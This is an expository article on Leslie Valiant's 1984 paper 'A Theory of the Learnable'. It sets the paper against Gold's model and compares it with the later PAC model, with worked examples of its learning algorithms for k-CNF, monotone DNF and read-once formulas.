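# Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper "A Theory of the Learnable" and the original PAC model

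## What did Valiant ask that earlier theories of learning had not?

*A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) is a nine-page paper in theoretical computer science by Leslie Valiant of Harvard University. Valiant defined mathematically what it means for a machine to learn a concept from examples in a feasible number of steps, and proved that machines can learn three classes of logical formulas in that sense. His definition grew into what researchers now call probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, though the textbook version differs from the original. A preliminary version of the paper appeared in the proceedings of the 1984 ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC). *Communications of the ACM* received the full paper in January 1984 and printed it that November, in its section on artificial intelligence and language processing.

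Valiant modeled his approach on computability theory. In the 1930s Alan Turing and others developed exact models of mechanical calculation, which let them prove that no procedure can solve certain problems. Valiant thought that learning, which is just as commonplace as calculation, deserved the same treatment, including proofs about its limits. He later told his former doctoral student Kearns (2017), in *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Leslie Gabriel Valiant*, that the paper is really about defining what one wants to achieve when one learns.

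Valiant counted a program as learned if a person or machine acquired it by any means other than explicit programming. Some human skills seem to be innate, and others consist of following memorised instructions. But people clearly learn many others, such as recognising a table, from experience, and can seldom explain how they do them. Machine learning would matter most for these skills, because programmers can't write an algorithm that nobody can state. Valiant considered only skills that involve telling whether a concept is true of given data.

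Valiant wanted learning machines that combined three properties. They should provably learn whole classes of concepts, and it should be possible to specify those classes. The classes should be nontrivial and suited to general-purpose knowledge. The machines should need only a polynomial number of steps. Other researchers had pursued each of these aims, but Valiant claimed that his attempt to reconcile them was new.

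### Concepts as formulas, and what counts as feasible

Suppose a machine has to learn to recognise tables from four facts about each object: whether it has a flat top (p1), stands on legs (p2), has a backrest (p3) and is wooden (p4). Each fact is a Boolean variable, with the value 1 for true and 0 for false. A wooden kitchen table has the description 1, 1, 0, 1, and a wooden chair 1, 1, 1, 1. A concept is a rule that assigns yes or no to every description, for instance "p1 AND p2 AND NOT p3". The kitchen table is a positive example of this concept, and the chair is not.

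Four variables allow 16 descriptions and therefore 2 to the power 16, or 65,536, different concepts. If the target might be any of them, examples teach the learner nothing beyond themselves. After the learner has seen the right answers for ten of the 16 descriptions, 64 ways of labelling the other six remain, and the examples give no reason to prefer any of them. Mitchell (2026), in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, traces this difficulty to David Hume's argument that nobody can generalise from examples without some additional assumption. Valiant assumes that the target belongs to a known concept class, such as the rules that join variables or their negations by AND. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, counts 3 to the power n such rules for n variables, because each variable can appear plainly, appear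 negated or be absent. Four variables therefore give 81 rules instead of 65,536 concepts.

Valiant admitted that it was controversial whether formulas of this sort can represent general knowledge. He pointed out that DENDRAL and MYCIN, the best-known expert systems of the time (programs that encoded specialists' knowledge as hand-written rules), used essentially no logic beyond such true-or-false propositions. He thought it would be overambitious to expect a learning machine to do more than programmers had managed by hand.

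Computer scientists usually call a method feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. On a machine that performs a million steps a second, a method that needs t³ steps for t attributes takes an eighth of a second for 50 attributes and one second for 100. A method that goes through all 2ᵗ descriptions takes about 36 years for 50 attributes and about forty quadrillion years for 100. Polynomial time is a rough standard for feasibility, since t¹⁰⁰ is also a polynomial, but it is enough to separate these two methods.

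### Gold's guessing game

Before 1984, the closest thing to a rigorous theory of learning was E. Mark Gold's 1967 account of language learning as a game between a teacher and a learner. Gold defined a language as a set of strings. The teacher chooses a language from a class the learner knows in advance, then reveals its members one at a time, without end. The teacher may use any order and repeat strings, but must eventually reveal every member. After each string, the learner guesses the language and gets no feedback. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is correct, even if it does not know it has reached that point. To learn the class, a single learner must succeed on every language in it, under every permitted order.

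Shafer's (2021) Berkeley lecture notes, which share the title *Language Identification in the Limit* with Gold's paper, illustrate the game with whole numbers. The teacher reveals 6, and the learner guesses the set containing only 6. After 18, the learner switches to the multiples of 6, and it keeps that guess after 60. After 14, it switches to the even numbers and does not change its guess again.

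A learner can learn the class of all finite languages by always guessing exactly the set of strings it has seen so far. Eventually it will have seen every string in the language, and its guesses will be correct from then on. Gold proved that adding even one infinite language to this class makes the class impossible to learn from positive examples.

Shafer gives a short proof, built on a lemma that Lenore and Manuel Blum published in 1975. Suppose some learner succeeds on the enlarged class, and call the infinite language L. Then there must be a finite sequence of strings from L after which the learner guesses L and keeps guessing it, whatever further strings from L it receives. Otherwise the teacher could present the members of L in turn and, between one and the next, always insert strings from L that make the learner change its guess. This would be a permitted presentation of L on which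 the learner never settles, so the learner would not succeed after all. The strings in the finite sequence form a finite language, which is also in the class. The teacher can present this language by giving the sequence and then repeating its first string forever. This presentation is permitted too, but the learner receives only strings from L, so it wrongly keeps guessing L.

Gold's theorem applies to every learner, whatever its speed, memory, biases or design. Johnson (2004) emphasizes this in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* because several cognitive scientists had read the theorem as a result about unbiased learners, or about languages with complicated grammars. Any single language, however intricate, is learnable in Gold's sense, since a learner that always names that language counts as having learned it. The difficulty arises from how the languages nest inside one another, because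 a learner that has guessed too large a set will never see a string that contradicts its guess.

### From the limit to a deadline

Gold's standard is very easy to meet for the concepts that interested Valiant. With a fixed number of Boolean variables there are only finitely many descriptions, so every concept is a finite set, and a learner can learn all of them in the limit by memorising examples. With 50 attributes this may take more than a quadrillion examples, but Gold put no bound on the number. In a 2011 interview with Communications of the ACM, Valiant said that with infinite data and computation there is no real problem, so a definition of learning has to be quantitative to be meaningful. He added that without the computational requirement, essentially everything would count as learnable.

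A deadline alone would have been too strict, however. A teacher who may choose the examples freely can show only wooden tables for as long as the learner has time to look, and the learner then cannot tell "flat top, legs, no backrest" from the same rule with "wooden" added. Valiant observed more generally that an arbitrary collection of polynomially many positive examples does not reliably determine even a single AND of literals (variables or their negations).

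Valiant's remedy was to draw the examples at random and to judge the learner on examples drawn from the same distribution. Suppose the learner's rule for tables includes the condition "wooden". If metal tables are common in the learner's surroundings, a random sample will very probably contain one, and the learner will drop the condition. If they are rare, the learner may well keep it, but the mistake will seldom matter. The trick in Gold's proof, where the teacher holds back part of the language, no longer works, because anything that is rare in training will also be rare afterwards. In Gold's model, how often an example appears carries no information. Shafer illustrates this with a colleague who orders pasta or soup at lunch and never salad. It makes no difference to Gold's learner whether the colleague has ordered each dish once or a million times.

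| | Gold, 1967 | Valiant, 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | An endless sequence of members of the target, in any order, with none left out | Random positive examples from an unknown distribution, an oracle that answers the learner's questions, or both |
| Standard of success | The guesses settle for good on exactly the right language | With high probability, a final rule that never says yes wrongly and seldom misses a positive case |
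| Time allowed | No limit | A polynomial number of steps |
| Kind of target | Sets of strings, finite or infinite | Boolean functions of finitely many attributes |

Like Gold, Valiant set a strict requirement for the learner. Gold's learner had to succeed for every order of presentation, while Valiant's has to succeed for every probability distribution, without knowing which one applies. Gold had also done some work on computational complexity. MIT CSAIL's publication list *E. Mark Gold* includes a 1978 paper on the complexity of identifying automata (simple abstract machines) from given data. But identification in the limit, the theory other researchers had developed, does not measure how many steps the learner takes. Valiant called this literature, known as inductive inference, the closest to his own in rigour. He noted that it dealt with formal grammars and recursive functions (those that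 some program can compute), but not Boolean functions.

### Why statistics did not seem enough

Statistics routinely deals with random samples and small errors, and Valiant expected the missing theory to exist already. His background was in algorithms and complexity theory, and he had followed artificial intelligence from a distance. In 2011 he recalled being puzzled that so many people in the field could work so confidently with such ill-defined concepts. Conference proceedings listed planning, search, reasoning, vision and learning side by side. He decided that learning was the most basic of these, though he was later unsure how he had reached that conclusion.

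Valiant told Kearns that his next question was "Why isn't statistics enough?" He had attended about eight lectures on statistical inference as an undergraduate, and reasoned that inference must have something to do with cognition, but that if it were the whole explanation, people would know by now. He read John Maynard Keynes's early book on probability and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's work on probabilistic reasoning. He found no quantitative account in either of when a learner has enough data or computation to learn.

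He likewise complained that Bayesian inference, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, draws no quantitative line between what is learnable in practice and what is not. For the table-recogniser with four attributes, a Bayesian learner could give each of the 81 AND rules a starting probability and revise all 81 after every example. With 50 attributes there are about 7 × 10²³ such rules. Bayesian inference is still valid, but no computer could revise that many probabilities one by one, and the principle gives no way to determine whether a shortcut exists.

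Pattern recognition was the more practical branch of the statistical tradition. Valiant cited Richard Duda and Peter Hart's 1973 textbook, which covers methods such as fitting probability densities to measurements and finding linear boundaries between categories. He objected that such work did not directly address the representation of general knowledge.

That is a fair remark about the textbook, but it leaves out the strongest statistical theory of the time. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published bounds on how large a random sample must be for the observed frequencies of all events in a suitable class to be close to their true probabilities at once, whatever the distribution. Applied to the event that a rule makes a mistake, the bounds give the number of examples a learner needs before the rule's error rate on the sample reliably indicates its future error rate. So half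 of what Valiant found missing from Keynes and Carnap, the half about data, already had an answer. The bounds do not cover how long it takes to find a good rule among the candidates. Servedio names Gold and Vapnik as the earlier formalisers of learning, and considers the 1984 paper new in making both statistical and computational considerations central. The paper's nine references include Duda and Hart, and a survey of inductive inference by Dana Angluin and Carl Smith, but nothing by Gold or Vapnik.

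Researchers building learning programs made little use of any of this. Mitchell, who helped organise the first machine learning workshop in 1980, recalls that the field had no theory of how many examples a learner needs. Tom Dietterich, who attended as a student, remembers about thirty people giving completely different talks, and a general belief that each problem had one right answer, a logical expression that the program should find. There were some guarantees. Mitchell's doctoral system kept track of every hypothesis consistent with the data, and one could prove that it would converge and could detect when it had, but that proof did not establish how long convergence would take.

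When Mitchell asked Valiant what the key idea had been, Valiant gave the example of formulas that are ANDs of clauses, where each clause is an OR of at most three literals. Deciding whether such a formula has any positive example is NP-complete, so most computer scientists believe no polynomial-time method for it exists. Yet a machine can learn these formulas in polynomial time, because it only has to do well on the inputs its source actually produces and can get very rare ones wrong. The answer surprised Mitchell, who would have named the framing itself, in which training and test examples come at random from the same source.

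## What exactly does the 1984 definition require, and is it the PAC model taught today?

The 1984 definition specifies what information the learner gets, how good the learned rule must be, and how quickly the learner must find it.

### What the learner receives

The 1984 model allows incomplete descriptions. Valiant describes an object by a vector, which gives each of t variables the value 1, 0 or *, where * means undetermined. A vector with no * is total. A concept is true of an incomplete vector exactly when it is true of every total vector that fills the gaps. Suppose the variables are, in order, "flat top", "legs", "backrest" and "wooden", and the concept of a table is "flat top AND legs AND NOT backrest". The vector 1, 1, 0, * is a positive example, because the object is a table whether or not it is wooden. The vector 1, 1, *, 1 is not, because the object might have a backrest and be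 a chair.

Valiant included the * so that the computation needed to learn a new concept would depend only on the variables that natural examples of it mention. A machine that has been learning for a long time may have an enormous number of variables, including concepts it learned earlier, and most have nothing to do with a concept such as "table."

The learner has two sources of information. The routine EXAMPLES takes no input and returns a positive example drawn at random from an arbitrary, unknown distribution D over the positive vectors. The routine ORACLE takes a vector of the learner's choice and returns 1 if the concept is true of it and 0 if not. Valiant suggested that in a real system the oracle might be a human expert, a database of past observations or a deduction program.

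Drawing the examples at random keeps the teacher from having too much power. A teacher who could choose the sequence might use two vectors as binary digits and spell out the whole program, which would be programming rather than learning. An oracle alone can be too weak. Suppose the concept is true of exactly one total vector. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, considers an adversary who answers no for as long as possible. Each no eliminates at most one candidate, so with n attributes the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 questions. Questions about incomplete vectors don't help, because the answer is always no. A single call of EXAMPLES identifies the concept by returning the one vector that satisfies it.

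EXAMPLES never returns negative examples. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) cites a related early paper in which Valiant defends this choice by saying that one may want to discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed without having to do the same for non-elephants.

### What counts as success

A class of rules is learnable under this protocol if a single algorithm meets the following conditions for every target rule f in the class and every distribution D:

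- Its running time is polynomial in the number of variables t, the size of the target and an adjustable parameter h.
- With probability at least 1 − 1/h, it outputs a rule g from the same class as f that meets two requirements. For every vector v, if g says yes then f says yes. And the vectors to which f says yes but g does not have a total probability of at most 1/h under D.

With h = 100, for instance, the learner has at least a 99 percent chance of finding a rule that never classifies a negative example as positive and misses at most 1 percent of positive examples.

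The definition needs one allowance for error and another for outright failure. Kearns, Li and colleagues illustrate both in *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning* with a learner that looks for an AND rule to tell lions from other animals. Midget lions are rare, so the sample may contain none, and a rule that includes "is large" then makes only a small error. But every lion in the sample might happen to be able to walk on two legs, as circus lions can. The rule will then include "walks on two legs" and miss most lions. A larger sample makes such bad luck less likely but cannot exclude it. Valiant used a single parameter, h, for both allowances to keep his theorems simple, and noted that two parameters would be more precise.

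Valiant also wrote that he had disallowed false positives only because the classes in his paper did not require them. For other cases he sketched a two-sided version, which adds a probability distribution over the vectors that are not positive examples of f. False positives are then allowed if their total probability under that distribution is at most 1/h. This short passage is the closest the paper comes to the model in today's textbooks.

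### The standard PAC model

In the standard model, as Servedio presents it, one unknown distribution D covers all descriptions, positive and negative. Each example is a random description drawn from D, with its correct label. The user chooses two numbers, ε and δ. For every target in the class and every D, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a rule whose error is at most ε. The error is the probability that the rule and the target disagree on a fresh description from D. The word "probably" in the model's name refers to δ, and "approximately" refers to ε.

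In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give an example with numerical attributes. A learner has to find out what "medium build" means for men, where the true definition is a weight of 150 to 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". This is a rectangle on a chart of weight against height. The learner draws the smallest rectangle that contains all its positive examples. That rectangle always lies inside the true one, so the learner errs only on points that are inside the true rectangle but outside its own.

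We can bound the gap using a strip along the inside of each edge of the true rectangle, just wide enough to have probability ε/4. If every strip contains an example, the gap lies within the four strips, and the error is at most ε. The chance that m random examples all miss a particular strip is at most (1 − ε/4)ᵐ. The chance that they miss at least one of the four is at most 4(1 − ε/4)ᵐ, which is no more than δ once m reaches (4/ε) ln(4/δ). For ε = δ = 0.05, 351 men are enough, however weight and height are distributed.

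| | 1984 model | Standard PAC model |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | Positive only | Positive and negative, with labels |
| Oracle | Answers the learner's questions | None in the basic version |
| Descriptions | May leave variables undetermined | Complete |
| Saying yes wrongly | Forbidden on every vector | Counts towards ε |
| Saying no wrongly | At most 1/h of positive examples | Counts towards ε |
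| Chance of failure | At most 1/h | At most δ |
| Learned rule | From the same class as the target | Any rule that is quick to evaluate |

A rule can pass under one way of measuring error and fail under the other. If only one object in a thousand is a table, the rule "nothing is a table" has an error of 0.1 percent, which is good enough in the standard model for ε = 0.01. The same rule fails in the 1984 model because it misses every positive example. A rule also fails in the 1984 model if it wrongly classifies even one description as positive, including a description that never occurs. In the standard model, a mistake on a description that never occurs adds nothing to the error.

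The last row of the table also matters in practice. Some classes are easy to learn only if the learner may state its answer in a different form from the target, as Warmuth points out in *Towards Representation Independence in PAC Learning*.

### Many versions and a name

Several versions of the model were in use by the late 1980s. Kearns, Valiant and colleagues described a box with two buttons, one for random positive examples and one for random negative ones. Each kind has its own distribution, and the learned rule may err on up to a fraction ε of each kind. They left out the * for simplicity and called this version the "learnability model". Blumer and colleagues used a single source of labelled examples, as textbooks now do.

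Such differences often don't affect which classes are learnable. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1988), in *Equivalence of Models for Polynomial Learnability*, gave conditions under which this holds for variants of the model. The two-button box is a simple example. A learner built for a single source can toss a fair coin before each example to decide which button to press. Positive and negative examples then each make up half of the mixture, so a rule with an overall error of ε/2 errs on at most a fraction ε of either kind. In the other direction, a learner built for two buttons can collect examples from a single source until it has enough of each label. If one label rarely appears, the learner can output a rule that always gives the other.

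The phrase "probably approximately correct" does not occur in the 1984 paper. Angluin defined "probably approximately correct identification", shortened it to "pac-identification", and credited the criterion to Valiant. In 1989 Warmuth cited Angluin's paper for the acronym. The phrase may be slightly older, since Angluin refers readers to a 1987 paper with Philip Laird for more on the subject. But the definition Angluin named already used labelled examples from one distribution, had separate parameters ε and δ, and allowed both false positives and false negatives.

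### Did Valiant introduce PAC learning?

Servedio credits the 1984 paper with introducing the PAC model but says the version he presents does not match it perfectly. He mentions the paper's incomplete examples and additional oracles, which he treats as extras. Hanneke and colleagues say the paper introduced a different model, in which the learner sees only positive examples, may query an oracle and must never classify a negative example as positive.

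The two-sided passage gives Servedio's view some support, as do the ideas the two models share: random examples from an arbitrary distribution, a test on the same distribution, and polynomial time. But none of the paper's theorems uses the two-sided version, and the definition they do use is not equivalent to PAC learning, because some classes are learnable in one model and not in the other.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the standard test of which classes have a PAC learner, leaving aside running time. It is the size of the largest set of points that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. For example, rules that label the numbers in some interval "yes" and all others "no" have a VC dimension of 2. They can label any two points in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. Blumer and colleagues proved that a class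 is learnable from random labelled examples, whatever the distribution, exactly when its VC dimension is finite. If the number of attributes n can grow, a polynomial number of examples is enough only if the dimension grows at most polynomially with n. Labelling d points in every way takes 2ᵈ different rules, so the 7 × 10²³ AND rules on 50 attributes have a VC dimension of at most 79.

Hanneke and colleagues consider a class even simpler by this measure. It contains the rule that labels every description positive and, for each description, a rule that labels only that one negative. No rule labels two descriptions negative, so the VC dimension is 1. A PAC learner can choose the all-positive rule unless it sees a negative example, which identifies the exception. It fails only if the exception is common but absent from the sample. For ε = δ = 0.05, 60 examples are enough, whatever the number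 of attributes.

A learner that must never wrongly accept a description has a much harder task. Positive examples never include the exception, and each yes from the oracle rules out only the description it was asked about. Suppose there are 50 attributes, all positive descriptions are equally likely, and h = 20. The learned rule must then accept at least 95 percent of the descriptions. If the learner has checked only half of them, its rule accepts at least 45 percent unchecked, so the probability that these include a randomly chosen exception is at least 45 percent. To bring this below 5 percent, the learner must check at least 90 percent of all descriptions, about a quadrillion. Linear threshold rules, which accept a description when a weighted sum of its attributes is large enough, include every rule in this class. By the same argument, they are not learnable under the 1984 definition,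 although they are learnable in the standard model.

The argument assumes that the learner can ask the oracle only about complete descriptions. Hanneke and colleagues assumed this for simplicity, but it matters for this example. With Valiant's original oracle, the learner can ask about a 0 followed by 49 *s. A yes means that the exception, if there is one, starts with 1. The learner can continue in this way and find the exception with about 50 questions. A small change to the class restores the difficulty. Let each rule accept every description with an even number of 1s, with at most one exception. The VC dimension is still 1, but the oracle now answers no to every description that contains a *, because some way of filling in the *s gives an odd number of 1s.

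### Between PAC learning and positive examples alone

So the 1984 model is stricter than PAC learning. Hanneke and colleagues also proved that it is less strict than learning from positive examples alone with the same ban on false positives. Their example uses half-planes, rules that classify all points on one side of a straight line as positive. Suppose the positive examples all lie on a circle. A line can separate any unseen point on the circle from the examples the learner has seen, so without an oracle the learner can't safely classify that point as positive.

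With an oracle, the learner can start by drawing the smallest convex polygon that contains the examples. At one of its corners, extending the two adjacent edges and adding a third line gives a triangle that contains all the examples and lies entirely on the yes side. The learner does not know which corner this is, so it tries each corner of the polygon in turn and asks the oracle about the three corners of the resulting triangle. If all three answers are yes, the whole triangle is on the yes side, and the learner can output it as its rule.

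Hanneke and colleagues use the same idea to answer the general question of which classes are learnable in the 1984 model. A series of oracle questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers, can replace a set of positive examples if every rule in the class that agrees with the answers classifies every example in the set as positive. They call such a series an adaptive-query compression scheme. They proved that a class is learnable exactly when every set of positive examples that fits some rule in the class, however large the set, has such a scheme whose length is polynomial in the number of attributes.

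For AND rules this is easy. With 50 attributes, about 140 trillion descriptions have a flat top, legs and no backrest. Two questions are enough to check them all, one with the other 47 attributes all set to 0 and one with them all set to 1. If both answers are yes, the target cannot contain a condition on any of those 47 attributes, so every description in the set is a positive example. In the class of rules with a single exception, each yes eliminates only one rule, so checking a set of a trillion examples takes a trillion questions.

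A learner can use short series of questions like this directly. It draws a sample, asks the questions that replace it, and then says yes only where all the rules consistent with the answers give yes. The target is one of those rules, so the learner never wrongly says yes. A short series can lead to comparatively few different final rules, so a final rule that covers a large random sample will very probably cover most future examples.

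These results do not settle which classes meet Valiant's full definition, because they count examples and questions rather than steps of computation, and they allow the learner to output a rule from outside the class. The half-plane method extends to any number of dimensions with a polynomial number of examples and questions, but Hanneke and colleagues have no polynomial-time version of it.

### Inputs that never occur

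Neither model's guarantee covers examples from a new source. Servedio compares a learner given such examples to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

Valiant argued in his closing remarks that the learner's rule has to agree with the teacher's only on the overwhelming majority of natural inputs, and that what either rule does with unnatural inputs is irrelevant. A learnable concept is then nothing more than a short program that distinguishes some natural inputs from others. If a population passes on a concept this way, its members may end up with quite different rules for cases that never arise. He suggested that thought experiments about unnatural situations may therefore be meaningless.

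This is hard to reconcile with his formal definition. A description that never occurs has probability zero under D, so wrongly saying no to it doesn't add to the learner's error. But wrongly saying yes to it violates the definition, because the ban on wrong yeses covers every vector. The learner that has to search a quadrillion descriptions for one exception may be searching for something it would never meet. The one-sided definition has no distribution over negative examples, so it can't treat some wrong yeses as rarer than others. The two-sided version has such a distribution, so a wrong yes to an input that never occurs doesn't add to the error. Valiant introduced his remark as a feature of the approach "if cast in its greatest generality", which fits the two-sided version better than the one his theorems use.

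## Which formulas did the paper prove learnable, and how do its algorithms work?

Valiant proved that three classes of formulas are learnable. A machine can learn k-CNF formulas (ANDs of clauses, each an OR of at most k literals) from positive examples alone. To learn monotone DNF formulas (ORs of terms, each an AND of variables without negations), it needs both positive examples and the oracle. It can learn formulas in which each variable occurs only once without any examples, but it needs much stronger oracles. The proofs for k-CNF and monotone DNF use the same lemma about random sampling.

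### How many draws are enough

Suppose an urn holds a very large number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions, and someone wants to draw marbles until the types they haven't seen make up less than 1 percent of the urn. Valiant defined L(h,S) as the smallest number of independent trials, each with at least a 1/h chance of success, for which the probability of fewer than S successes is below 1/h. L(100,S) draws achieve the goal with more than 99 percent probability.

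To see why, count a draw as a success if it produces a new type. Suppose that after all the draws the missing types still make up at least 1 percent of the urn. They were missing all along, so every draw had at least a 1 percent chance of success. But at least one type never appeared, so there were fewer than S successes. By the definition of L, the probability of this is below 1 percent. What counts as a success depends on the earlier draws, but the chance of success is at least 1 percent whatever those draws were, which is enough for the argument.

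Valiant also showed that L(h,S) is at most 2h(S + ln h). The expected number of successes in that many trials is at least 2(S + ln h). By Chernoff's inequality, a standard bound on how far a count strays from its average, the chance of fewer than S successes is then at most (2/e)^S divided by h. For ten types and h = 100, the formula gives 2,922 draws, about 1.5 times the exact requirement of just under 1,900.

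The lemma also lets a machine ignore irrelevant variables. Suppose natural examples of a table mention only 30 variables in total. The machine can collect L(100,30) examples, at most about 6,900, and ignore every variable that none of them mentions. With 99 percent probability, fewer than one in a hundred later examples will mention an ignored variable. The number of examples needed doesn't depend on how many variables the machine has.

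### Learning k-CNF by deleting clauses

Suppose a cinema gives a discount to anyone who is a student (p1) or over 65 (p2), and a learner sees only customers who received it. With k = 2, the learner considers the eight clauses that are not always true: the four literals p1, NOT p1, p2 and NOT p2, and the four ORs that combine a literal of p1 with a literal of p2. It starts with the AND of all eight, which no customer can satisfy.

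The first customer is a young student, described as 10. The learner deletes the three clauses that this customer fails: "NOT p1", "p2" and "NOT p1 OR p2". The next customer is retired, described as 01, and fails "p1", "NOT p2" and "p1 OR NOT p2", so the learner deletes those too. Two clauses remain, "p1 OR p2" and "NOT p1 OR NOT p2". A student over 65, described as 11, fails the second, and deleting it leaves the correct rule, "p1 OR p2".

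Students over 65 are rare, however, so the sample may contain none. In that case, the learner keeps "NOT p1 OR NOT p2" and wrongly refuses these students the discount, but it makes no other mistake.

The general algorithm works the same way. It starts with every clause of up to k literals and deletes each clause that a positive example fails to satisfy. If the example leaves some variables undetermined, a clause survives only if one of its literals is definitely true. The resulting rule never wrongly accepts a description, because it contains all the target's clauses and perhaps some others. The learner never deletes the target's clauses, since every positive example satisfies them.

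Valiant bounded the number of examples by treating the clauses like the types of marble. If the current rule rejects a positive example, that example fails at least one clause, which the learner then deletes. So as long as the rule rejects at least 1/h of positive examples, each new example has at least a 1/h chance of causing a deletion. With t variables, there are fewer than (2t)ᵏ⁺¹ clauses to delete. After L(h,(2t)ᵏ⁺¹) examples, the probability that the rule still rejects at least 1/h of positive examples is therefore below 1/h.

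Servedio describes the method as reducing k-CNF to plain ANDs. The learner treats each possible clause as a new variable and learns an AND of these variables. The new variables depend heavily on one another, since "p1 OR p2" is true whenever p1 is, but the guarantee for ANDs still applies because it holds under every distribution.

Valiant's bound is loose. For plain ANDs (k = 1) over 10 variables with h = 100, it gives about 81,000 examples. Servedio cites a 1987 result by Blumer and colleagues for any learner that picks a rule consistent with its sample from a finite set H. A rule with an error above ε agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that at least one such rule in H agrees with the whole sample is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of rules in H. This is no more than δ once m reaches (1/ε)(ln|H| +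 ln(1/δ)).

There are 3¹⁰ ANDs over 10 variables, so about 1,560 examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.01. Most of the difference from Valiant's bound arises because he allowed for 400 clauses, while a plain AND over 10 variables can contain only 20 different literals. L(100,20) is at most 4,922. For 3-CNF over 50 variables, Valiant's bound is about 20 billion examples and the later bound is about 11 million.

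Angluin noticed that the learner's answer matches a majority vote of the formulas still consistent with the positive examples, with ties counted as rejections. These formulas are exactly the ANDs of some or all of the surviving clauses. If a description satisfies all the surviving clauses, every formula accepts it, and so does the learner. If it fails a clause c, each formula that accepts it has a counterpart, the same formula with c added, that rejects it. So at least half the formulas reject it, and the learner does too.

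Valiant illustrated the theorem with a world of robots and elephants. If one robot recognises elephants by a rule that can be written as a k-CNF formula, it can teach all the others to recognise them by calling out "elephant" whenever one appears. He knew of no polynomial-time method for learning CNF formulas with clauses of any length, and found the question of whether one exists tantalising because it looks simple.

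### Learning monotone DNF by shrinking examples

Suppose an alarm should ring if a door is open (p1) while the system is armed (p2), or if someone presses the panic button (p3). The target formula is "p1p2 OR p3", where p1p2 means "p1 AND p2". The learner starts with a rule that accepts nothing. Its first example is 111, where all three conditions hold.

The learner now tests which conditions matter. It replaces the first value with a * and asks the oracle about *11. The oracle answers yes, because the panic button is enough, so p1 stays undetermined. The oracle also answers yes to **1 but no to ***, so the learner restores the last value and adds the term p3 to its rule. The rule does not cover the next example, 110. The oracle answers no to *10 and to 1*0, and yes to 11*, which gives the term p1p2. The learner has found the whole formula with two examples and six questions.

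Each term found this way is a prime implicant, meaning that it guarantees the target is true but would not if any one of its variables were removed. The rule therefore never accepts anything wrongly. A monotone formula has only one DNF without superfluous parts, and its terms are the prime implicants. If there are d of them, the learner adds at most d terms, because each one covers an example that the earlier terms did not and so cannot repeat them. Finding a term takes at most t questions, so dt questions are enough. The terms correspond to the marble types, so L(h,d) examples are enough.

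Without the examples, the learner can face the same kind of search as for a concept that is true of only one description. This happens in a class that Angluin constructed. With 50 variables grouped into 25 pairs, the target accepts a description if both members of some pair are true, or if a hidden term is true. The hidden term contains one variable from each pair, so there are about 34 million possibilities. A learner with no examples can find it only by asking about the description that makes exactly the right member of every pair true, which may take more than 33 million questions. Valiant's algorithm needs at most 6,122 examples and 1,300 questions for h = 100. If the examples include the description that only the hidden term covers, the learner shrinks it to that term. If they don't, that description is probably too rare to matter.

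Angluin showed that the learner can avoid asking about incomplete descriptions when the formula is monotone. It can set the variables in the term it is testing to true and all the others to false, then ask about that single description. If the target accepts it, it also accepts every description in which additional variables are true.

Valiant thought it would be especially significant if a machine could learn monotone DNF without the oracle. In *Proper Learning of k-term DNF Formulas from Satisfying Assignments*, Liśkiewicz, Lutter and Reischuk note that a later theorem by Natarajan rules this out for efficient learners that must output a monotone DNF formula and never accept an input that the target formula rejects.

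### What goes wrong with negations

People find DNF formulas easy to understand, and Valiant expected that any practical learning system would have to handle them, including those with negations. His procedure partly carries over to such formulas, but negations create two difficulties.

Deciding whether a DNF formula is true for every way of filling the gaps in an incomplete description is NP-hard, so there is probably no polynomial-time method. When every variable is undetermined, the problem is to decide whether the formula is always true. The learner therefore can't quickly check whether its rule already covers an incomplete example. Valiant assumed for this case that all examples are complete, and guaranteed a formula that works only for complete descriptions. The learner still asks the oracle about incomplete ones, and even a teacher who knows the formula may have no quick way to answer.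 Valiant suggested that a teacher might have some other way of answering, perhaps without knowing how it works, and could use it to pass on the concept.

The other difficulty is that Valiant's bounds, L(h,d) examples and dt questions, depend on the formula's "degree" d, which can be much larger than the number of terms in the shortest equivalent DNF formula. The degree is the largest number of terms in any equivalent DNF formula that consists of prime implicants, none of them redundant.

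Even so, the degree can be too small for Valiant's bound on the number of questions to hold. The formula "p1p2 OR (NOT p1)p3" has degree 2, which should limit the learner to six questions. But suppose the examples are 111, 110 and 001, in that order. The learner shrinks 111 to p2p3, which is also a prime implicant, then 110 to p1p2 and 001 to (NOT p1)p3. It has then asked nine questions and found three terms. The other two terms make p2p3 redundant, but the learner had not yet found them when it added p2p3. Angluin's version of the result avoids the problem by counting all prime implicants.

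A general DNF formula can have exponentially more prime implicants than terms. In *On the Learnability of Disjunctive Normal Form Formulas* (1995), Aizenstein and Pitt constructed a formula on which every algorithm that greedily collects prime implicants takes exponential time. This rules out Valiant's approach for DNF in general, though not every other method. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that learns most DNF formulas, for certain natural definitions of "most".

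### Formulas in which each variable occurs once

The alarm rule "p1p2 OR p3" also belongs to Valiant's remaining class, because no variable occurs twice. Formulas in this class may nest ANDs and ORs to any depth. Valiant's algorithm finds them exactly, without examples, but it needs two new kinds of question in addition to those the ordinary oracle answers:

- Is there a prime implicant that contains all of these variables?
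- Does every prime implicant that contains a variable from one group also contain a variable from another?

The algorithm builds the formula up from single variables, joining parts alternately by AND and by OR. Two parts belong in the same AND if every prime implicant that involves one also involves the other, as with p1 and p2 in the alarm rule. Two parts belong in the same OR if swapping one for the other in a prime implicant gives another prime implicant, as with p1p2 and p3. Valiant showed that the number of questions grows no faster than t³.

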